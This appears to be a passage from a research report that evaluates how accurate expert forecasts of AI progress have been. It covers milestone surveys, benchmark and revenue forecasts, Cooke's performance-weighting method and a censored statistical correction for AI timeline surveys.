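| Experts' chance within 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

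This is good calibration for so few outcomes, but someone who knew in advance that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The experts estimated the overall pace well but gained little from distinguishing between tasks. They did know something about which milestones would come sooner. When Levermore reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random, the score was worse, at 0.31. That draw was probably unlucky, since the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

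The experts mostly overestimated progress in games and underestimated it in language and coding, and these errors cancelled in the total. AI had not reached four of the eight milestones that they gave at least even odds: three games (StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes) and folding laundry. It had reached six that they gave lower odds: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python code, explaining its own play in a game, and two kinds of question answering. Levermore likewise concluded that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

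#### Rounding and judgment

Levermore had only three points on each forecast and used the lower probability for any date between two of them. If the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, Levermore counted the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%, and warned that this penalised the experts unfairly. The rounding makes little difference to the score. Drawing straight lines between the published points instead gives an expected total of 9.2 milestones and a Brier score of 0.22.

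The verdicts on which milestones had been reached are a larger source of uncertainty. Labs may have had abilities they did not disclose, and a milestone could count as "feasible" even if nobody had tried it. Another judge might also have disagreed with some verdicts, such as the one, three months after ChatGPT's release, that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. The experts would have been slightly too optimistic if the number was seven and far too pessimistic if it was 15.

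The score also covers only the fixed-probabilities form of the questions, and the choice of form affected some of these forecasts, as it did those for HLMI. Respondents to that form gave a top-forty song a 50% chance within ten years, while respondents to the fixed-years form gave it 27.5%. Levermore compared the two forms for ten milestones and found that forecasts were later in the fixed-years form for five, earlier for two and no different for three.

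#### The milestones in December 2026

By August 2026, ten years after the survey, the date by which the experts gave AI even odds of success had arrived for 28 of the 32 milestones. Linear interpolation between the published points implies that AI should have reached 18 or 19 milestones by then. Testing that would require judging the 22 milestones still open in 2023 against their original wording.

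Two of the milestones that the experts thought furthest away are in mathematics. They gave AI a 10% chance of winning the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, within 15 years (by 2031) and a 50% chance within 35 (by 2051). They gave it a 10% chance of proving theorems good enough for the top journals within ten years (by 2026) and a 50% chance within 50 (by 2066).

AI has since proved much harder things than Putnam problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The milestone requires only that a well-resourced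 lab could build a system to win the Putnam within a year, and after this proof it would be very surprising if none could. That puts the milestone about 25 years ahead of the date by which the experts gave it even odds.

The theorem milestone is less clear-cut because it requires more than proofs. AI must produce such theorems routinely and autonomously, and must also come up with the statements to prove. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so a strict judge could decide that AI has met the requirement to prove theorems but not the requirement to generate them. Even so, AI met the part that looks harder about 40 years before the date by which the whole milestone was given even odds.

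These errors are large in years but less extreme in probability. The experts gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Four of the 32 milestones had a chance of 10% or less within ten years, so a calibrated panel would expect about 0.4 of them to arrive in that time. If the milestones were independent, the chance of two or more arriving would be about 1 in 20. But the same advances in mathematical ability produced both early arrivals, so they count as little more than one surprise. Also, milestones that were given even odds of arriving by dates in the 2050s and 2060s can so far surprise us only by arriving early.

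### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's panelists made a much more recent forecast about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were open in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts collected from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

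The mathematical results came within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann proof.

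Whether the answer to LEAP's question is now "yes" depends on the terms given in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They require "credible reports" from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Without credible reports, the answer is "no".

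The Clay Institute has not declared either problem solved under its prize rules. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute's position in December 2026 was that a formal computer check alone does not meet those rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. In the interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland gives the other conditions as publication in a qualifying outlet and a wait of at least two years. A proof published in late 2026 could not win the prize before late 2028.

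If a "credible report" means that the prize conditions have been met, the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the answer for 2030 is still open. But the written terms mention only a report that someone has found a solution, not the prize. Under a looser reading, a statement from the Clay Institute could settle the question well before the two years are up.

The scores depend heavily on which reading is used. The experts' 10% for 2027 gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes". Mayland gave 2% for 2027, citing the two-year rule, and would get a penalty of almost zero for "no" and 0.96 for "yes". If the answer for 2030 is "yes", the penalty would be 0.64 for the experts' 20% and 0.36 for Mayland's 40%.

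Many panelists with low forecasts cited the Clay Institute's rules, and many doubted that systems like today's could do such creative work at all. Events have supported the first reason so far and refuted the second. An analyst who simply recorded "no" for 2027 would fit a correction for excess optimism about AI in mathematics, when most of the experts had underestimated it. Before fitting a correction, the analyst would have to separate forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of what an institution will certify.

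### Revenue, risk and public attention

Forecasts about the effects of AI have been both too high and too low. AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

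Part of the revenue error came from an outdated figure in the question. AI Digest told forecasters that revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

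AI Digest's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. The forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but it can't be scored because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Any question that depends on a company's own categories can be lost this way, and the losses may not be random.

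A larger set of scored forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. Prieto calculated the probability that each forecast distribution gave to values at or below the outcome, as Ganics and colleagues did for economists' histograms. Over all the questions, these probabilities were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign of bias.

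The even spread combined opposite errors on different types of question. The Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference. A single bias correction fitted to all the questions would have been close to zero and left these errors in place.

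Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. Graphics chips became expensive after the pandemic, when supply chains were disrupted and cryptocurrency miners were buying them. Several questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

The forecasts were only modestly informative. Their average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. This means that, on a geometric average, forecasters put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the outcome as a flat distribution would, compared with 4.5 times for all numerical questions. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes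 were known. In Metaculus' own analysis of its AI questions, forecasts of yes-or-no events had a Brier score of 0.207, which Metaculus regards as clearly better than a coin flip.

Prieto found no relation between accuracy and either how far ahead the forecasts looked or the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question. If most of the error was shared among forecasters, one would expect larger crowds to be no more accurate.

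### Panels against simple rules

In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which supports averaging. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. The Institute explains that simple rules did well because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

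Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate over all the questions. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A correction based on forecasts of other technologies could therefore move AI forecasts in the wrong direction.

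Participants' accuracy on these near-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored nearly the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better (p = 0.39).

The panel was about right on benchmarks, and so were the forecasters with later dates for HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that the panel's accuracy would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. But as Epoch AI explains, two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure the distance to HLMI.

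### Location and width by type of question

The errors of location differ by type of question:

| Type of question | Forecasts were | Size of the error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | 11 points on MMLU, 20 on Cybench, at least 19 on LiveCodeBench Pro | Same direction in 2021, 2022 and late 2025, but mixed in AI Digest's survey |
| Milestones in language, coding and mathematics | Too late | Decades for the two in mathematics | One survey |
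| Milestones in games and robotics | Too early | Unknown until AI reaches them | One survey |
| Revenue and other economic measures | Mixed | Half the true revenue in 2025 | Slightly too high up to 2023, much too low in 2025 |
| Computing power and research papers | Too high | Varied by question | One tournament, with temporary causes |
| Public concern | Too high | Three times the outcome | One outcome |

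Forecasts of benchmark scores have the most consistent bias, but even there a correction could easily overshoot. MMLU scores rose about 1.85 times as much in the first year as Hypermind's forecasters expected. Multiplying the rises that AI Digest's panel forecast by the same factor, with scores capped at 100%, would have improved the Cybench forecast from 62% to 85%, close to the true 82%. But it would have moved the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 72%, when the result was 40.7%. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error would have grown from 10 points to 18. The two panels had different members, and the later one had seen several years of fast progress.

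The table also has fewer independent outcomes than rows. MATH and MMLU were in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, and a few language models produced most of the surprises on all the benchmarks. Adding another benchmark from the same year may therefore reveal almost nothing more about the size of the forecasts' shared error.

Errors of width are harder to measure, because most of these studies published medians or single probabilities. AI Digest's survey is the exception. About a third of its forecasters also gave 80% intervals:

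| Question | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

Of all 906 intervals, 77% contained the outcome, which is close to the target and far better than in the euro-area survey of economists. Coverage was lowest for revenue and Cybench, where the median was also badly off. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the median was nearly exact, coverage averaged about 82%. These forecasters' intervals therefore seem to have been about wide enough, with most of the excess misses coming from intervals centered too high or too low. But the 906 intervals are for only seven outcomes, all one year ahead, and the people who chose to give intervals may have been the more careful ones.

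The Metaculus evidence on whether forecasts were too narrow or too wide is mixed. When the tournament's forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far off, with more outcomes below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. This suggests that the lower tails were too thin. But an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, suggests that forecasters were underconfident. Prieto fitted a recalibration to the set's 23 yes-or-no outcomes, which implies multiplying the forecasters' log odds by about 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 (no change) to about 7.

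## Weighting experts by their record on other questions

A plain average gives every panel member equal weight, even if some are much better forecasters than others. An analyst can instead give more weight to members who did well on questions with known answers. This is attractive for AI timelines because the test questions don't have to be about the milestone itself. The best-known version is Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where nobody may observe the quantity being estimated for decades.

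### Cooke's classical model

Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the method. The analyst first collects seed questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. For every question, each expert gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

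The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits those percentages. Write $p_j$ for the four stated probabilities and $s_j$ for the shares of the N true answers that fell in each interval. The analyst calculates

$$R=2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j},$$

which is zero for a perfect match. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, R approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the chance of getting an R at least as large as the expert's, so it runs from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

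The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_j$ is the share of that range taken up by interval j, and the analyst uses a uniform scale, the information score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j},$$

averaged over the seed questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

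An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but it is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Without a cutoff, experts could sometimes gain weight by misreporting their beliefs. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted average of the experts' forecasts the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions. The forecast for the question of interest is a linear pool with the resulting weights.

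#### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose on every question, expert A's 90% interval spans 60% of the range, expert B's spans 30%, and both medians are in the middle of the range.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 4 | 3 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 |
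| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 70% | 30% |

For A, R is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.89), or 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that value 83% of the time. B's intervals are half as wide as A's and missed four answers, compared with two for A. A cutoff between 0.10 and 0.83 would remove B, so the analyst would compare A's forecasts alone with the weighted average of both.

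The weights are very sensitive to a few outcomes. If B had missed only two answers, one on each side, B would get 78% of the weight. If B had missed six, three on each side, B's calibration score would be 0.002 and B would get less than 1% of the weight. The information score changes much more slowly, so calibration usually determines the weights.

### Testing the weights on other questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, which were used to set the performance weights. On those same questions, the performance-weighted forecast had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weighted forecast in all but one study. The product's geometric mean was 3.4 times as high.

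This comparison is biased toward performance weights, because the analyst has already used the answers to choose the experts. Robert Clemen therefore removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result of nine or more would occur by chance about a fifth of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant.

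Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If experts are weighted by the probability they gave to these results, their weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst removes a tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads, leaving only a 32% chance for the missing tail. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over all ten tosses, the combined forecasts give the actual results a probability about 100 times lower than the forecast based on the full record does.

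The reply is right about the bias, which makes the test exaggerate the damage from fitting weights to a short record, but some of the damage is real. In the coin example, a forecast of 68% would typically give the results of ten fresh tosses of a fair coin half the probability that a forecast of 50% would.

Colson and Cooke used larger test sets. They set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The average gain fell from 3.4 times to 1.44 times. In the worst study, on surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well.

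*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, by an average factor of 1.63. The gain came from narrower forecasts. The average calibration score was lower with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weighting thus made forecasts more informative without making them much less reliable, but these results don't show that it can correct a miscalibrated panel.

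Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to more than luck. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would make no systematic difference if the members were equally good. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. They estimate that differences in skill are real in about four-fifths of the panels.

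Even so, the weights for a particular panel can be unstable. One ice-sheet study had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 of these questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. They conclude that the tests support the weighting method in general but not any one set of weights.

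### Why economic panels gain less

Performance weights have done less well on surveys of economists. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried several ways of weighting the European Central Bank's panel, including by past performance and by least-squares regression. Few of the methods beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but with that many methods, some were likely to do well by luck.

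One obstacle is that panel members come and go, so few have a long record. In *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) needed a nearly continuous record for each member of the European panel, so they dropped everyone who had missed five or more quarters in a row. Only 14 of more than 100 forecasters remained, and even their records had gaps to fill.

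Shared errors are another obstacle, because even perfect weights can't reduce an error that affects everyone on the panel equally. Weighting can help more if some members are less exposed to the shared error or give much better calibrated intervals than others. Such differences in calibration may explain why the classical model, which scores whole distributions, has done better than weights for point forecasts.

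#### Skill that depends on the times

Weights based on past performance also assume that the best forecasters will remain the best. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tested this on the European panel from 1999 to 2018. They included only people with at least 50 forecasts of a variable, which left between 21 and 34. For each forecaster j, they fitted

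$$e_{jt}=\alpha_j+\lambda_j\bar e_t+\varepsilon_{jt},$$

where $e_{jt}$ measures the forecaster's error in survey t and $\bar e_t$ is the panel's average error. If everyone were equally good, every α would be 0 and every λ would be 1. Rich and Tracy rejected this in 11 of 12 tests, which covered growth, inflation and unemployment, two horizons, and both point forecasts and histograms. Earlier studies of this panel and the American one had found little sign that any members were better than their peers, but those studies allowed for only one kind of difference between forecasters.

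Few people were consistently better, however. Most either had a low α and a high λ and did relatively well in calm periods, or had a high α and a low λ and did relatively well in volatile ones. Among 28 forecasters of unemployment, the one who ranked first under the calmest conditions fell to 23rd under the most volatile, and another rose from 25th to first. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because underestimates of α tend to come with overestimates of λ. But if the pattern is mostly real, weights based on calm years could favour the wrong people in volatile ones, when the forecast matters most.

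People who did well on one variable or horizon tended to do well on others, with correlations typically between 0.7 and 0.8 for histograms but only 0.2 to 0.4 for point forecasts. The higher correlations for histograms may reflect habit as much as knowledge. Someone who always gives wide histograms will do relatively badly in calm periods and well in volatile ones, whatever the variable.

American data suggest that differences in forecasters' skill are harder to detect at longer horizons. In *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, Clements (2020) compared forecasters' scores with those of imaginary forecasters given randomly reassigned scores. For probability forecasts of output growth at the shortest horizon, the forecaster a quarter of the way down the ranking scored 0.39 (lower is better), while luck alone would usually give 0.52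 to 0.71. At the longest horizon, four quarters, the forecaster at that rank scored 0.80, within the range of 0.78 to 0.88 expected from luck. The results for inflation at four quarters were borderline.

#### Newer methods on 14 forecasters

Chernis and colleagues used a more flexible method on their 14 forecasters. In the version that did best for growth, a decision tree groups forecasters by past accuracy and pulls the weights within each group towards a common value. This helps when records are short, because there are fewer separate quantities to estimate. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and a changing constant and error variance correct the location and width of the combined forecast.

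The test covered forecasts of euro-area growth two quarters ahead from 2005 to early 2021. The typical error of the central forecast was generally within about 3% of that from a simpler method whose weights drift gradually. The CRPS for the whole distribution improved more, often significantly, but fixed weights remained competitive. The advantage over drifting weights came mainly from the end of the global financial crisis. Single trees also worked better than groups of 250, another sign that so few data can't support a complicated scheme. Because the drifting and fixed weights were both fitted to past outcomes, the test does not show how much any of these methods gained over a plain average.

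### Seed questions for AI forecasters

For an AI seed question, experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% values for something measurable within months, such as the best score on a named benchmark, METR's next time-horizon estimate or a company's quarterly revenue. They could also estimate a value that already exists but is unpublished, such as a model's score on a private test. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked LEAP's panelists about company valuations, hiring and the building of very large data centres, which would also be suitable subjects.

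The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is poorly suited to this kind of weighting. In 2023, the average respondent answered only three or four questions about narrow tasks. Many of those tasks are years away, and an analyst can't tell which of the four intervals a task falls in until AI can do it or the last interval has begun. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to large groups when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They recommend interviews or supervised meetings, which would be difficult with thousands of people.

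LEAP is more promising because it surveys the same people every month. A search in early December 2026 found no published count of how many of each member's forecasts have been settled. The number is probably still small, because many of the forecasts are for 2027, 2030 or 2040. Two of the forecasts already described, on the best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score and METR's 80% time horizon, are for the end of 2026. Since the classical model often uses only about ten seed questions, some members could have a long enough record within a year or two.

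Ten benchmark questions would not be independent tests, though. If one new model pushed all ten scores above an expert's 95% values, the expert's calibration score would be less than one trillionth, even though the expert had been surprised only once. Most of the panel would probably get very low scores for the same reason, so the weight would go to the few members who had expected fast progress or given very wide intervals. Seed questions about revenue, hiring, robotics and public opinion would reduce this problem, but they are less closely related to what AI can do.

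#### From benchmarks to timelines

The classical model's tests show that skill on some seed questions carries over to others in the same study. They can't show that it carries over to the question of interest, whose answer is usually still unknown. For AI timelines, skill at forecasting over months would have to carry over to forecasting over decades, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

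Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy on other questions. Colson and Cooke cite them as support for performance weighting, because selecting them gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in a geopolitical tournament. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores more than the subject experts did, and participants' near-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates of risk.

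Weighting AI Digest's panel by benchmark accuracy would have had little systematic effect on its HLMI date, because people who gave early dates were about as accurate as people who gave late ones. It could still have made the date less stable by concentrating the weight on fewer people. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one common version of the classical model gave all the weight to one expert. AI researchers disagree so widely about automation that relying on one of them could produce almost any forecast.

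Rich and Tracy's correlations for histograms suggest that the habit of giving intervals that are too narrow may carry over better than knowledge does. If so, seed questions could identify people whose long-range distributions are probably overconfident, even though they can't identify whose dates are right. But the economists' horizons differed by only a year. Questions from the XPT that settle in 2030 will extend the evidence somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to study how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether people who are accurate over the longer period hold different views of long-term risks.

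## Fitting and testing a correction for AI surveys

An analyst could in principle fit EMOS to the milestones in an AI survey, but limited searches in early December 2026 found no published example. One likely reason, given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes. Recalibration is more common for forecasts that AI systems make about other subjects, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes it as worthwhile there.

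The closest thing to a calibration test of an AI survey compares the number of milestones respondents expected AI to reach with the number it reached. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and also analysed the answers from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 3.92 milestones by January 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and it reached two. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, with an interval from 0 to 4, and AI reached one. Both panels look slightly too optimistic, but chance could easily explain the gaps between forecast and outcome. Such a comparison also can't separate an error in the centre of the forecasts from an error in their width.

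### A regression on the logarithm of time

The following model is an illustration, not an established method. It applies EMOS to the logarithm of the time until a milestone arrives, because errors in such forecasts tend to grow with the horizon and a one-year error matters more for a two-year forecast than for a 30-year one.

Write T for the number of years from the survey to the milestone, M for the logarithm of the panel's median time, and S² for the variance of the panel's distribution of log times. Then

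$$\log T\sim\mathcal N\bigl(a+bM,\;c+dS^2\bigr).$$

With a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, the forecast is unchanged. Changing a multiplies every forecast by the same factor, so a = 0.18 makes them all about 20% longer. The coefficients c and d set the width, as in weather forecasting.

The coefficient b measures how much the panel knows about which milestones will come first. It would be near zero if respondents gave similar answers for every task, regardless of difficulty. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found signs of something similar across survey rounds. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. Respondents seemed to be partly forecasting a date and partly giving a number of years away that sounded reasonable.

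For weather, every training case has an outcome. For AI, many milestones haven't arrived, and the fit has to use them too. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the corrected mean and standard deviation for milestone i, and let $t_i$ be its arrival time or, if AI hasn't reached it, the time since the survey. With $z_i=(\log t_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$L=\prod_{\text{reached}}\frac{\varphi(z_i)}{\sigma_i}\;\prod_{\text{unreached}}\bigl[1-\Phi(z_i)\bigr].$$

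The likelihood uses the probability density at the arrival time for each milestone that has been reached, and the probability of no arrival so far for each one that hasn't, which statisticians call a censored observation.

For example, experts gave many of the 2016 milestones a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A log-normal curve matching those forecasts gives a 75% chance that such a milestone is still unmet after seven years, so its absence then is little evidence about the forecast's accuracy. For beating the best human players at Angry Birds, the experts gave the same three probabilities for 2, 4 and 6 years. A log-normal curve with a median of 4 years and a spread based on the other two times gives only a 10% chance that this milestone is still unmet after seven years, so its absence then is evidence that the forecast was too early.

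Under the model, every milestone eventually arrives. An analyst would have to handle answers of "never" with a separate probability, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does for artificial general intelligence. Otherwise, a few answers of 100 million years would dominate S².

### What happens without the unreached milestones

Fitting only the milestones that have arrived, whose errors are easy to measure, makes the experts' forecasts look too long even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 milestones all have the forecast of 5, 10 and 20 years, and their arrival times follow exactly that distribution. After seven years, about 25 of them have arrived. All of these came before the ten-year median, and half came within 5.4 years. An analyst who used only these 25 would conclude that the experts' times were nearly twice as long as they should be.

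The 2016 survey shows the same effect. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for all 32 narrow milestones, and Alexander estimated the year in which AI reached 11 of them by 2023. A simple version of the model sets b = 1 and d = 0 and fits only a and c. The table applies two such fits to a milestone that the experts put ten years away:

| Forecast | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
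|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' typical answers | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Fitted to the 11 reached milestones | 4.9 years | 7.6 years | 11.8 years |
| Fitted to all 32 milestones | 6.1 years | 11.8 years | 22.8 years |

Fitting the correction to all 32 milestones lengthens the experts' times by about 18% and keeps the width close to what they gave. Fitting it to only the 11 reached milestones instead shortens the times by about a quarter and makes the forecast too narrow.

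The 2022 survey gives a more extreme example. By Alexander's account, ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey ended, whereas the experts' median forecasts for them were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. Fitting a to those five alone would divide every forecast by about 25. This correction would have moved the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2060 to around the start of 2024.

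In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions research on AI forecasting should address first. The experts' highest priorities included how to validate partly unresolved forecasts. The censored model is one way to do this, but it needs a correct list of which milestones are still open, and that list is not entirely certain.

Some milestones may be unreached only because nobody has tried. Levermore, who scored the 2016 forecasts, thought this was the main reason AI had not won at Angry Birds. The 2016 questions asked when a task would be feasible, so counting a feasible but untried task as unreached makes the experts look more optimistic than they were. Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but makes the 2016 and 2019 surveys harder to compare.

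Analysts also disagree about the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as reached in March 2020, while Levermore and Alexander counted it as unreached three years later. Alexander's article even lists two milestones, making video from a new angle and transcribing speech, as reached in its table for 2016 and unreached in its table for 2022.

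A few of the 2022 questions don't fit the model. AI Impacts kept the original wording for comparability, so the questionnaire still included winning at poker, which AI had done in 2019. The experts' median forecast for this milestone was 2027. They were wrong about what AI could already do, and the actual time from the survey to the milestone is negative, so it has no logarithm.

### How many outcomes are there?

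Even with every verdict settled, a fit is only as good as the number of independent outcomes behind it. When errors are roughly normal, the relative standard error of a fitted width is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

for k independent outcomes. The 40 quarters used for American inflation give 11%, if the quarters are independent. Seven outcomes, as in AI Digest's 2025 survey, would give 27%.

The 32 milestones are far from independent, since a single advance in language models can bring several of them closer. If we assume their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of experts makes them equivalent to about two independent outcomes, and the standard error of the width is roughly 50%. That formula was designed for averages, however. A calculation for squared errors around a known centre gives about four effective outcomes and a standard error of 37%, which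 still leaves the width very uncertain.

A standard error of 50% matters a great deal over long horizons. The table takes the pooled HLMI forecast from Adamczewski's reanalysis and multiplies its distances from the median, in log time, by one half and by one and a half:

| Width multiplier | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2037 | 2047 | 2069 |
| 1 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
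| 1.5 | 2028 | 2047 | 2189 |

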